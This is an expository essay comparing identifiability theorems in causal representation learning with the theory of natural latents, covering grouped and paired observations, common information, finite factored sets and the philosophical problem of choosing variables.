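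Suppose two DNA latents influence two RNA latents, with no influence in the other direction. If all four strengths are 1, the rows for the DNA latents are both (1, 1), and the assumption fails. If the rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), it holds. With influences in both directions, each group of two would need four independent rows. The matrix has only two columns, one for each latent in the other group, so the assumption would fail whatever the strengths. A third group could add the missing columns.

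The second assumption restricts the mixed derivative ∂²φ/∂x∂y, which describes how the two latents interact. Neither this derivative nor its own derivatives may be zero throughout any region. The mixed derivative must not be a product of a function of x and a function of y, and swapping x and y must change it by more than a constant factor. The assumption excludes linear influences with Gaussian noise, for which φ(x, y) is proportional to xy and the mixed derivative is constant. A variant of the theorem allows the product form but places stricter conditions on the pattern of influences.

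Under these assumptions, the latents are component-wise identifiable up to reordering within each group. They may depend on one another, and the learner needs no separate auxiliary variable or temporal order.

#### How the grouping enters the proof

Write Alice's model as the logarithm of the density of x:

log p(x) = Σ_m [φ̄_m(s_m) + log |det J_m(x_m)|] + Σ λ_ab · φ(s_a, s_b) + a constant.

Each J_m is the Jacobian of the inverse of f_m. Because the mixing splits along the groups, every bracket depends on only one group. If we differentiate with respect to one latent in the first group and then one in the second, all the brackets become zero, including the troublesome terms for the mixing functions, and only the interaction between those two latents remains.

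Differentiating again with respect to another latent in the first group gives zero, because the remaining expression doesn't contain that latent. Bob's model has the same density for x, so the same derivative must be zero in his model. If one of Bob's latents combined two of Alice's from the first group, the derivative would contain extra terms, and the two assumptions ensure that these terms cannot cancel for all values of the latents. So each of Bob's latents depends on only one of Alice's.

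With a single group (M = 1), there is no second group to differentiate with respect to, so the term for the mixing function remains. Morioka and Hyvärinen point out that this case is the general, unidentifiable problem x = f(s). A finer given division leaves fewer latents mixed together in each group. With thirty latents, one group leaves all thirty mixed, three groups of ten leave ten mixed in each, and thirty groups leave nothing to unmix because each contains only one latent.

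The proof doesn't depend on how we record the readings within a group, so it still holds if we apply any smooth invertible transformation to the RNA measurements. But it relies on the split between groups, and mixing a DNA reading into the RNA group would generally destroy that split.

#### Simulated cells and teapots

Morioka and Hyvärinen learn the latents by training a classifier to distinguish real samples from artificial ones that combine one cell's DNA data with another's RNA data and a third's protein data. This shuffling breaks the links between groups but leaves each group intact, so the classifier has to learn those links. They tested the method in four settings, each with three groups and ten latents per group.

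| Experiment | Influences among the latents | What the learner observes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation | No cycles | Ten numbers per group, mixed by a random neural network | 65,536 |
| Second simulation | Cycles, and 30 further latents that are never observed | As above | 1,048,576 |
| Gene network | A standard simulator of gene regulation, with 30 of 60 genes hidden | As above | 262,144 |
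| Images | As in the second simulation | One picture of a teapot per group | 1,048,576 |

The method recovered both the latents and the influences between groups better than the six methods it was compared with in the first three experiments and the two in the last. It did so even though some experiments violated its assumptions. For example, the gene simulator follows differential equations that the pairwise model cannot represent exactly.

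The comparison is weaker evidence for the value of the grouping, because the competing methods also received the correct groups. To make the comparison fair, Morioka and Hyvärinen gave each of them a separate encoder per group. One competitor was the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, which looks for latents that several views share, and these data contain none. All four experiments used the correct group labels, so they don't show how much Morioka and Hyvärinen's method depends on them. Assigning some readings to the wrong group would test this.

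### Which latents appear in which group

The theorems so far make incompatible assumptions about what the chunks have in common, and they recover different latents as a result.

| Theorem | Assumptions about the chunks beyond their labels | Latents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gresele and colleagues | Both depend on all the latents, which are independent; the noise disturbs each latent separately and in sufficiently varied ways | Shared latents, one by one, including the noise of that view |
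| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Some latents are exactly equal in both; the others can vary freely around their old values | Shared latents, as a block |
| Yao and colleagues | Each depends invertibly on its own subset of the latents | Latents shared by any set of views, as blocks; latents specific to one view if they are independent of the shared ones |
| Morioka and Hyvärinen | They have no latents in common; latents in different groups interact in pairs, in sufficiently distinct patterns | Latents specific to each group, one by one |

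In the example of the two touching vessels, the temperature belongs to both chunks, so the grouping theorem doesn't apply, but the theorem for partial views does. A learner who knows the labels but not which latents the chunks share would not know which theorem to use.

*Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the pattern of which latents appear in which groups is identifiable for every latent and every group, up to a single reordering of the latents. In the paper's example of a meeting, each participant's remarks form a group, and the latents are the ideas behind the discussion. An idea may appear in the manager's and the designer's remarks but not in the engineer's.

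It has three assumptions. First, Alice's and Bob's models must both map their latents smoothly and invertibly onto the same set of observations. Second, at some setting of the latents, the gradients of the readings in each group must span the directions of all the latents that appear in that group, so a group with three latents needs at least three readings. Third, the learned model must have no more links between latents and groups than the true one.

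The last assumption excludes Bob's rotation if one panel depends only on temperature and the other only on pressure. Alice's model then has two links. If Bob rotates the latents by 45 degrees, each panel depends on both of his, so his model has four links and the learner rejects it. But if each panel depends on both temperature and pressure, both models have four links. Bob may then keep his rotated latents, and the theorem is still correct, because his pattern of links is the same as Alice's. The theorem identifies which panels each latent appears in, but not necessarily the latents themselves.

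This is a form of sparsity, but unlike the condition of Zheng and colleagues, it still holds when a laboratory stores sums of readings from the same group. Re-encoding a group does not change which latents appear in it or which directions its gradients span, so the learner needs the correct groups but not the correct coordinates within them.

The assumption about the number of links is difficult to apply directly because the learner doesn't know the true number. Instead, the practical method looks for latents that give few strong links. Li and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated systems, each with six latents and three groups of six readings. They scored the recovered links between latents and groups with the F1 measure, which penalizes both missed and false links and is 1 for a perfect result. The method scored 0.96, compared with 0.80 without the search for few links.

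Their theory also identifies which latents are influenced by the past and which influence what comes next. The method recovered a latent's complete role, including its groups, in 85% of cases. They then applied it to 118 recorded meetings with four participants each. A classifier using four latents chosen for their influence on what came next predicted the next speaker 45.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for four latents chosen at random. This modestly supports the recovered influences over time but doesn't test the recovered pattern of groups, since nobody knows which ideas lay behind each participant's remarks.

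## Whether the division is the same side information

The theorems for views and groups start from labelled chunks, and so does Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents. This suggests a charge against natural latents, in four steps:

1. The distribution of an undivided observation fixes no latent.
2. Adding a division makes the latent unique.
3. So the division supplies the information that was missing.
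4. Causal representation learning counts such a division as side information.

If all four are right, natural latents require the same side information as other identifiability results, although the literature on them doesn't name this requirement. No published work appears to make this comparison directly, so the argument combines results from both literatures.

*Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* comes closest. It points out that structure is much easier to derive from several variables than from one undivided whole, because several variables can be conditionally independent of one another. But the theory of natural latents rests on Bayesian networks, in which the variables are given in advance. The article's question is where the variables come from, and why people have a concept of a strawberry but not of half a strawberry joined to half a table. It doesn't bring in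 identifiability theorems. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's research programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, mentions disentangled representation learning as a field with similar tools and motivations, but doesn't compare its theorems with his.

### Undivided data and unrestricted models

On undivided data, every function of X is a natural latent, and nonlinear ICA leaves infinitely many sets of independent latents to choose from.

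Both failures depend on letting the latents produce the observations in any way. Restricting the mixing function can make undivided data sufficient, but such restrictions usually depend on the coordinates in which the data were recorded, so they replace one kind of prior knowledge with another. The first step of the charge therefore holds for unrestricted models, which are the relevant ones here because Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any mediator.

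### Which condition makes the latent unique

A division alone doesn't make a latent unique, since the same two chunks can have many mediators and many redunds. Uniqueness requires the latent to be both a mediator and a redund, and the division matters because we can't state either condition without it.

Redundancy is harder to satisfy than mediation. A mediator always exists, but under most distributions the only exact redunds are constants, and there is no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that there is at most one. One could object that uniqueness follows only because the conditions exclude nearly every candidate.

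A latent can have a lower redundancy error if it leaves some of the shared information unexplained. Two Gaussian measurements with a correlation of 0.8 share 0.74 bits, and a latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits per measurement. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that leaving 0.05 bits unexplained lowers this minimum to 0.26 bits. But approximately natural latents are only approximately unique.

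This objection doesn't set the two theories apart, because identifiability theorems don't guarantee that their latents exist. The content theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes that both images in a pair have exactly the same content. A small random change in content between the two images would violate that assumption, just as a little noise breaks exact redundancy.

The theories do differ in whether anyone can check that their conditions hold. Whether a natural latent exists depends only on the joint distribution of the chunks, so agents with enough data can check. Many identifiability theorems rest on assumptions about the hidden process. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem about contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same image. The theorem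 requires the alterations to spread evenly in all directions in the space of true latents, and nobody can verify this without already knowing the true latents.

### A shared bit and a copied style

We can compare the two theories on a pair of views with two bits each:

X1 = (c, s1) and X2 = (c, s2).

The content c is a fair bit that appears in both views. The style s1 is another fair bit, independent of c, and s2 is a copy of s1 that flips with some probability.

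Suppose first that the flip probability is 50%, so the two styles are unrelated. Each view determines c, and the views are independent once we know c, so c is the only exact natural latent.

The match extends beyond this example to any two views x1 = f1(c, s1) and x2 = f2(c, s2) whose mixing functions are invertible and whose styles are independent of each other given the content. Invertibility makes c a redund, and the independence of the styles makes it a mediator. By Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem, every natural latent over the two views is then an invertible function of c, which means the content is block-identifiable. This elementary consequence of the theorem doesn't require smooth densities, and the learner doesn't have to know how many content variables there are. However, it does require the styles to be independent given the content, which the content theorem does not.

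If the flip probability is now 10%, the two views share 1.53 bits, 1 from c and 0.53 from the styles. Every combination of styles can still occur with either value of c, so c remains the largest redund, and the Gács–Körner common information is 1 bit. An exact natural latent would have to be a redund, and therefore a function of c, but no function of c can account for the other 0.53 bits, so no exact natural latent exists.

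Four candidates vary in how close they come. The last uses the best exact mediator for two noisy copies of a bit. For this flip rate, *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* works out that the mediator is a hidden bit w, which each style copies with an error rate of 5.3%.

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given X1 | Uncertainty given X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1.53 | 0 | 0 | 1.53 |
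| c | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| (c, s1) | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (c, w) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All figures are in bits. Adding the first view's style to the content gives a slightly smaller total error than the content alone, because a style that the second view copies 90% of the time is nearly redundant. The two errors are equal at a flip probability of about 11%, and above that the content alone has the smaller error. A search for the most nearly natural latent would therefore give a different result on either side of 11%, whereas the common part is c at every flip probability strictly between 0% and 100%.

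Alice can still get a translation guarantee for c. It is a redund, so every exact mediator determines it, and Bob can compute it whether he uses (c, s1), (c, w) or all of X1. However, c doesn't explain everything the views share. Wentworth and Lorell's converse, that only natural latents guarantee translation, doesn't contradict this, because it applies only when Alice's latent is also a mediator.

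Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite work on paired views that uses the two halves of the definition separately. Some theories assume that the views are approximately independent given the content, which is mediation. Others assume that one view adds little about the content once the other is known, which is the stochastic form of redundancy. These theories concern how much data a later task requires. The content theorem relies on neither assumption.

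#### Does the content theorem cover bits?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume continuous latents with smooth densities, so their results don't strictly apply to discrete latents. They expect the results to hold more broadly but leave this to future work, although their own image data include a discrete latent, the object's class.

Their conclusion still holds for the two bits, but by a different argument. In the continuous theorem, the style can move a little in every direction, and a series of small moves can connect any two styles. A function that never changes within a pair therefore can't depend on style. With discrete styles, we have to require directly that, for each content value, a chain of possible pairs connects any two styles. A style bit that sometimes flips meets this requirement. A four-valued style that only swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 doesn't, so whether the style is in {1,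 2} or {3, 4} would count as content.

The training objective doesn't carry over either. It rewards an encoder for spreading its output evenly over a cube, which no function of a single bit can do. For discrete data, we could instead look for the pair of functions that always agree and whose common value has the highest ordinary entropy, which defines the Gács–Körner common part. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues turn a generalization of that definition into an optimization problem that a neural network can solve approximately from samples.

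The theories disagree even when the variables aren't binary. Suppose c and the two styles are Gaussian, and the styles are independent of c but have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The content theorem now applies and block-identifies c. But the views still share 0.74 bits of information given c, so there is no exact natural latent.

### What the second chunk adds to the first

The third step of the charge is that the division supplies the missing information. But Hyvärinen and colleagues argue that an auxiliary variable must contain information that isn't in x, and a division of X seems to add nothing to X, since dividing the record (X1, X2) leaves its entries unchanged.

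The two claims are compatible if we treat X1 as the observation and X2 as the auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues explicitly allow this; for example, x can be the present state of a time series and u its past. X2 contains information that X1 doesn't, so it can help identify the latents behind X1. But if we already have the whole record, the division adds only the location of the boundary between X1 and X2.

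Their learning method, in which a classifier tells genuine pairs of x and u from shuffled ones, shows how a learner uses that fact. To prepare the shuffled pairs, someone has to know which columns of the data to shuffle. With unlimited data, the ideal classifier's score for a pair is

log p(x1, x2) − log p(x1) − log p(x2),

and the average of this score over genuine pairs is the mutual information I(X1; X2). This is also the quantity that a natural latent has to explain. In both theories, the learner finds latents through the dependence across the boundary, and with no boundary there is no such dependence to study.

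A boundary nevertheless gives the learner much less information than an auxiliary variable. Specifying how to split a hundred readings into two chunks takes at most 99 bits, however many vessels we measure. A batch number with three equally common values adds 1.58 bits per vessel, or about 1,585 bits for a thousand vessels. An auxiliary variable also includes a boundary, the one between it and the readings. If someone scrambled the batch number together with the readings, the learner would no longer know what to condition on.

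#### A boundary in the wrong place

Knowing the boundary is enough only if it separates the two copies of c. If one chunk had both copies and the other had both styles, the natural latent would correctly be a constant, but it would carry no information about c.

Morioka and Hyvärinen's theorem assumes that the mixing function splits along the groups. This is a claim about how the data arose, so a misplaced boundary makes it false. Wentworth and Lorell make no comparable claim, so their division can't be false, but it can be uninformative, and their theorem doesn't help them avoid that.

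Using X2 as the auxiliary variable u also fits natural latents badly in one respect, because the main theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires each latent to have a smooth probability density given u. An exact redund is a function of X2, so given X2 it has only one possible value and no density. The theorem therefore excludes every exactly redundant latent. It can cover a noisy version, but if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, X2 shifts only the means of the latents behind X1, not their variances, and the latents remain linearly mixed.

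### Recovering the truth and guaranteeing a translation

Whether a division counts as side information in causal representation learning depends partly on how the term is defined. Morioka and Hyvärinen's theorem requires a given grouping, but they present the grouping as an alternative to supervision and interventions. They describe it as a weak constraint that many data sets already satisfy because the readings come from different sensors or places. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the human judgement behind a choice of augmentations is arguably a form of weak supervision. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) take the broader view that many methods in the field work by aligning a learned representation with something known to stay the same across parts of the data. If side information is defined broadly, as anything beyond the distribution of the undivided observation, the division qualifies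 under any of these descriptions.

A more serious objection is that the two theories use the information for different purposes. The goal of causal representation learning, as Moran and Aragam define it, is to recover the true latents and the dependences among them. Wentworth and Lorell want only to translate between two agents, who might both be wrong about what produced the data.

Nelson and colleagues draw this distinction for neural networks. A model is statistically identifiable if separate training runs always produce the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Statistical identifiability is defined with a tolerance ε. For any two optimal runs with representations f and f′, there must be a simple change h such that f and h(f′) differ by at most ε.

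They prove a result of the statistical kind for the internal layers of many networks, including autoencoders and language models. Suppose a network's final outputs are the same in every optimal run, and the part of the network after the internal layer stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the internal representations agree up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with a tolerance proportional to √(2L + L²). This guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, since the square root is 0.14 when L is 1% and 0.46 when L is 10%.

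For an autoencoder, this guarantees translation even though the data are undivided. It avoids the first step of the charge by restricting the models to networks that roughly preserve distances. This restriction again depends on how we record x, because re-encoding the data changes the distances between observations. In a language model, by contrast, the data already come divided into the preceding text and the next word.

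To conclude that runs that agree have recovered the truth, Nelson and colleagues have to add the assumption that the real process that generated the data also roughly preserves distances. They must also assume that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly.

Natural latents follow the same pattern. The theorem's guarantee of translation covers any model that Bob might hold, including the true one if it meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose that Alice and Bob's shared distribution is accurate and that the true latents mediate between the chunks. Alice's natural latent is then a function of the true latents. If each chunk also determines the true latents, they are natural too, and Alice has recovered them up to relabelling.

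Without redundancy, Alice learns only a summary of the true causes. Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, which is lit when they are in different positions. Two cameras photograph the lamp but not the switches, and the photographs have nothing else in common. The natural latent is whether the lamp is lit. The true causes are the positions of the switches, which can't be recovered from whether the lamp is lit. Alice and Bob can translate perfectly between their concepts of a lit lamp, but neither can discover how the switches are set. Most identifiability theorems exclude this case by assuming an invertible mixing function, under which the observations determine every latent.

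The difference in purpose therefore qualifies the charge but does not refute it. An identifiability theorem already guarantees translation between any two agents whose models satisfy its assumptions, because identifiability is defined by comparing two models of the same data. Wentworth and Lorell extend the guarantee to a much wider range of models for Bob, but only when Alice's latent is of a special kind.

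Both kinds of guarantee can also fail when the agents' predictions agree only approximately. Wentworth acknowledges in a reply to a reader that the theorems aren't always robust to this, though he says a version based on algorithmic information theory is. Nelson and colleagues report a related finding by Beatrix Nielsen and others that two language models can predict the next word almost equally well, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have different representations in the layer before the output.

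### Blocks and components

Mediation and redundancy refer only to the natural latent as a whole, so they determine Λ at most up to an invertible function. If we replace Λ by any invertible function of Λ, the chunks are still independent given it (mediation) and each chunk still determines it (redundancy).

In the four-register example, one chunk holds a and b and the other holds their copies. The natural latent is the pair (a, b), which has four possible values. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows all 4! = 24 relabelings of these values. Component-wise identifiability would allow only the eight that keep the two bits separate, which swap the bits or leave them in place, and invert neither, one or both. The other sixteen mix the bits, for example by replacing b with a record of whether a and b differ.

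This matters for Wentworth's wider programme, which Erik and colleagues describe as claiming, among other things, that most cognitive systems choose from a roughly discrete set of abstractions. They use a gear to illustrate what this rules out. One system might track the gear's rotational velocity and its temperature, while another tracks a weighted combination of the two, with weights that could vary continuously. If two chunks both reveal the velocity and the temperature, the natural latent contains both quantities, so a single combination wouldn't qualify. But two different combinations together contain the same information as the original pair, so they qualify equally well. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't explain why anyone would have separate concepts of velocity and temperature.

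The problem is milder for Nelson and colleagues because their representations agree up to a rotation, which linear ICA can undo if the components are independent and non-Gaussian. A natural latent, however, is determined only up to an arbitrary invertible function. Separating its components using only its distribution is nonlinear ICA on undivided data, so the original impossibility result applies to the components within the block.

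Some of the seven divisions of the registers give a alone and others give b alone, so Alice and Bob could separate the two bits by also agreeing on one division of each kind. However, each added division is another thing they must agree on. In the theorem for many partial views, comparing different sets of views separates the shared latents in much the same way.

The table compares what each theory starts with and what it returns.

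| Theory | Given | Assumed | Recovered | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | A division that both agents use | Same distribution; Bob's latent mediates; Alice's mediates and is redundant | Alice's latent, as a function of Bob's | Any invertible function, if both latents are natural |
| Gács–Körner common part | A division into two chunks | Nothing else | The largest redund, often a constant | Any relabelling |
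| Paired views | Which two images form a pair, and the size of the content block | Equal content; freely varying style; smooth, invertible mixing | The true content | An invertible function of the whole block |
| Auxiliary variable | A value of u for every sample | Latents independent given u, and varied enough effects of u; smooth, invertible mixing | Each true latent | Order, and an invertible function of each |
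| Groups without shared latents | Which readings belong to which group | Mixing that splits along the groups; pairwise, asymmetric and varied interactions | Each true latent | Order within a group, and an invertible function of each |
| Repeated training runs | The same data and kind of model | Identical outputs; little distortion of distances | Another run's representation | Rotation, reflection, shift and a small error |

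Natural latents are closest to paired views. In both cases the learner finds what the chunks have in common, and finds it as a block. With an auxiliary variable u, the components can be separated because the theorem also assumes that they are independent of one another given u. Morioka and Hyvärinen separate components using only a division as side information, but they also make assumptions about how each latent interacts with latents in other groups. Whether a theory recovers blocks or components therefore depends on what it assumes about the latents, not on the division alone.

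Identifying a block doesn't determine its causal role either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation preserve the correspondence between blocks of low-level variables and single high-level variables under interventions on a block. It takes the blocks and the low-level and high-level models as given. For natural latents, the question is further from an answer, because mediation and redundancy are conditions on a probability distribution and don't specify the effects of interventions.

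The charge is therefore right that natural latents depend on a kind of prior information that identifiability theorems also use, and that the two theories have the same solution for paired views with unrelated styles. But Wentworth and Lorell do state this dependence, contrary to the charge. They introduce the shared division with the word "crucially" and list it among their assumptions. They don't explain how two agents would come to share a division, and their theorem gives no guarantee for agents who divide the same observations differently.

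## Whether the division can be derived instead of assumed

If Alice and Bob could each compute the division from what they observe, they wouldn't have to agree on one beforehand. In a 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theory offered no way to do this. At the time it had three candidate definitions of a natural abstraction. The first was the smallest latent that makes the variables independent, the second was the information that reaches distant variables, and the third was whatever survives repeatedly redrawing each variable at random, given the others. All three definitions take the variables as given, and a simple change of variables can completely change which abstractions they pick out.

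### Two particles, described twice

Their example is a pair of particles on a line. Suppose the positions x1 and x2 are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9. They share

I(x1; x2) = −½ log2(1 − 0.9²) = 1.20 bits.

A physicist might instead record the centre of mass, m = (x1 + x2)/2 if the masses are equal, and the separation, d = x2 − x1. Apart from scaling, this is a 45-degree rotation, and the positions can be recovered as x1 = m − d/2 and x2 = m + d/2. Because the two positions have equal variances, m and d are independent, so they share no information.

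The effect on natural latents is clearer if the particles always stay on the same side of the origin. Suppose both are near +1 or both near −1, equally often, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.1. Either position reveals the side almost with certainty, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is very nearly an exact natural latent, with 1 bit of information. The separation d is the difference between the two errors and is independent of the centre of mass m, so the only natural latent over m and d is a constant. The side can still be read from m but not from d, so it is no longer redundant.

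No rule can choose a division of continuous data from the distribution alone. The Darmois construction can turn any two continuous readings into two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. After this conversion, correlated particles and independent ones have the same distribution, so a rule that ignored how the readings were recorded would have to treat both cases alike.

### The appeal to locality

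Wentworth replied that the division comes from physics. The local, causal structure of the universe, he wrote, gives a strongly preferred way to "slice it up". Nobody would choose variables that rotate together the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses don't present the states that way. How we describe each patch doesn't matter here, because mediation and redundancy don't change when we re-encode a patch by itself. A reply in the discussion of Rimon's donuts adds that an agent's sensors and actuators also have locations, which fixes some of the division for the agent. Its writer concedes that locality doesn't determine how large the patches should be.

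Jenner was not convinced. He considered the centre of mass and the distances from it a perfectly reasonable description of many particles, and physicists have a good reason to use it. Under the laws of motion, if two bodies act only on each other, their centre of mass moves at a constant velocity however the distance between them changes. This makes the centre of mass a useful variable even though it belongs to neither body's region of space.

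He also pointed out that a series of local changes can produce a global one. If the hundred detectors of the toy vessel are in a row, we can add the first reading to the second, the result to the third, and so on down the row. Each step is reversible and involves only two neighbours, but after 99 steps the last entry is the sum of all hundred readings.

The damage this does depends on the number of steps. Suppose we allow only ten rounds, and in each round we pair up neighbouring detectors and re-encode each pair in any reversible way. Each new reading then depends only on old readings within ten places of it, and we can recover each old reading from new ones within ten places. So the first forty new readings are enough to recover the first thirty old ones, and they depend on nothing from the right half of the vessel. The same is true of the last forty, with the sides swapped. Thirty detectors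 are enough to tell hot from cold almost perfectly, so temperature is still a natural latent over these two chunks, which leave out only the middle twenty readings.

Locality can therefore protect a latent that has many copies spread over a wide area, as long as we limit how far a change of description can reach. That makes it plausible that agents with similar senses start from similar chunks. But Wentworth's reply has us assume an arrangement in space instead of a division, since we have to know which detectors are neighbours. If dependence fades with distance, a modeller might work out the arrangement by placing strongly dependent detectors close together, but she would still have to start with the hundred separate readings.

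### Finite factored sets

The same gap exists in causal inference. Judea Pearl's methods take a list of variables and their joint distribution, and infer which variables influence which. In a 2021 talk, transcribed as *Finite Factored Sets*, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this "kind of cheating" because the methods use more than statistics. They also use what he calls "factorization data", meaning how someone has divided the world into variables.

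Garrabrant starts instead from a finite set of possible outcomes, and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. Four outcomes have fifteen such variables. He then looks for a factorization, which is a set of variables, called factors, where every combination of values corresponds to exactly one outcome. The numbers 0 to 3, for instance, can be factored into "small or large" and "even or odd". According to MIRI, a set of four outcomes has four factorizations, counting the one with a single factor, and a set of sixteen has 181,880,899,201.

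Given the factors, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. By Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. So if we observe that two variables are independent and assume that this isn't a coincidence, we can infer that their histories have no factor in common.

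A noisy telegraph line illustrates his main example. The line carries one bit at a time and flips it 20% of the time. The sender sends a 1 in 30% of cases.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 sent, 1 received | 0.24 |
| 1 sent, 0 received | 0.06 |
| 0 sent, 1 received | 0.14 |
| 0 sent, 0 received | 0.56 |

The sent bit X and the received bit Y are dependent, but from this alone Pearl's methods can't determine whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both. We can, however, define a third variable, V, which records whether the two bits differ. Errors are equally common whichever bit the sender chose, so X is independent of V. Y and V are dependent, because 37% of the received 1s are errors, compared with 10% of the received 0s.

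Garrabrant's slides for *Finite Factored Sets* prove that X must come before Y. A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on, and the histories of X and V have no factors in common. We can compute X from Y and V, so every factor in X's history is also in Y's or V's. None are in V's, so all of them are in Y's. Likewise, we can compute V from X and Y, so all of V's factors are also in Y's history. Since V isn't constant, it depends on at least one factor, which X doesn't depend on. Y therefore depends on everything X depends on and at least one more factor.

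Pearl's methods could reach the same conclusion if someone added V to the list of variables. X and V are independent but become dependent once we know Y, so a standard algorithm would draw arrows from both into Y if it assumed no hidden common causes. Garrabrant's approach doesn't require anyone to think of V first. Giving Pearl's methods every possible variable wouldn't provide the same benefit, because many of these variables are functions of one another, which makes the methods fail.

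In this example, we can recover X and V from the four probabilities alone, without labels on the outcomes. There are three ways to pair the four outcomes on the diagonals of a 2 by 2 grid, and the rows and columns are independent only if the products of the two diagonals are equal. Only one pairing satisfies this, because 0.24 × 0.14 = 0.06 × 0.56, and the rows and columns of that grid correspond to X and V.

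#### What Garrabrant still takes as given

A model in Garrabrant's sense begins with a set W of "observably distinct worlds", so someone has to decide which worlds an observer can tell apart. The outcomes must also have suitably unequal probabilities. If the sender sends 0 and 1 equally often, the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. V is then independent of both X and Y, so two of the three grids fit, and no factored set can account for both independences. The two toy detectors have the same symmetry, and a fair sixteen-sided die is even more symmetric.

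The definitions cover only finite sets. Garrabrant's open problems include extending them to infinite sets and inferring from raw data with "fewer ontological assumptions".

Factors also can't serve directly as chunks. They are independent of one another, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. We need chunks that overlap in their histories, and we still have to choose them. Suppose someone loads the sixteen-sided die so that only one product structure fits, with the factors f, row and column. The natural latent is f for the chunks (f, row) and (f, column), the row for (row, f) and (row, column), and the column for (column, f) and (column, row). Finding the factors cuts the candidates from millions to three, but it doesn't determine which of the three is the latent.

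### Variable choice in philosophy

In the philosophy of science, Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* had already used pairs of particles to make a similar point about causes. The particles' positions are independent, and each particle stays where it is unless somebody moves it. Spirtes asks how replacing the variables with an equivalent set impairs causal inference. He notes that whether an action manipulates a single variable depends on which other variables are in the description. If we push the first particle two centimetres to the right and leave the second alone, we change only one of the two positions, but we change both the centre of mass and the separation.

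In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends the result to linear causal models in general. He takes it to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could help choose one. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which combines green and blue in a way that looks contrived to us but would look simple to someone who had grown up with it.

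James Woodward argued, also in 2016, that some choices of variables are still better than others for causal explanation. In one of his examples, the choice determines whether a train's route counts as a cause of its arrival at the station. The train arrives whichever way a switch sends it. If a single variable describes the switch, the arrival doesn't depend on it. If each track has its own variable, a common test for causation holds the unused track fixed, and the arrival then depends on the track the train took.

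Woodward's criteria favour variables that we can manipulate independently, that have stable relationships across circumstances, and that give a sparse network of causes. Pressure does well because it persists long enough for people to measure and control it, and the physics of gases explains why it persists. Once we have settled on the aim, his reasons are objective in that they depend on the system and not on anyone's taste. They also concern what happens when somebody acts, which is information that a joint distribution doesn't contain.

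Others doubt that such criteria are strong enough. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, had complained that Woodward's earlier theory lacked effective constraints on variables, and so couldn't explain why abstract explanations in biology or economics are sometimes the best. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* gives a more mundane justification, which is that scientists have to work with the measurements, data and modelling techniques they have. The article calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability". On that view, two agents would share a division if they had the same instruments.

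One proposal uses the data to look for faults in a set of variables already chosen. Total cholesterol, for example, is badly defined because it adds up two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart, so the result of raising it depends on which kind we raise. Casini, Moneta and Capasso show in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that such variables can also mislead standard causal search, and they use independent component analysis to detect them. The linear form of this analysis finds the same components whether the data contain the original readings or their sums and differences. It would not help with the Gaussian particles, though, because they have too much symmetry.

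### Searching over divisions

Rimon suggested that a program could try every division and rank the results by usefulness. The agents would then have to share a score instead of a division. For the four registers a, a′, b and b′, where a′ copies a and b′ copies b, three reasonable scores give three different answers.

| Score | Division selected | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Most information in the latent | Either one that separates both pairs of copies | (a, b) |
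| Least information shared between the chunks | a, a′ in one chunk and b, b′ in the other | A constant |
| Best prediction of a third copy of a, using as few bits as possible | a or a′ alone in one chunk | a |

The first two scores become useless if the search also covers re-encodings of the data. The first would select two copies of the whole observation, and the second would select readings re-encoded until they share nothing. A sensible score has to strike a balance between these extremes, and the balance we choose affects which latent is selected.

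The third score avoids both extremes because it is defined relative to a purpose. The information bottleneck, a well-known method of this type, compresses one variable while keeping its information about a chosen target. But somebody has to choose the target, and that choice separates what the agent uses from what it predicts. If Alice wants to predict a copy of a and Bob wants to predict a copy of b, their searches will end with two latents that are independent of each other.

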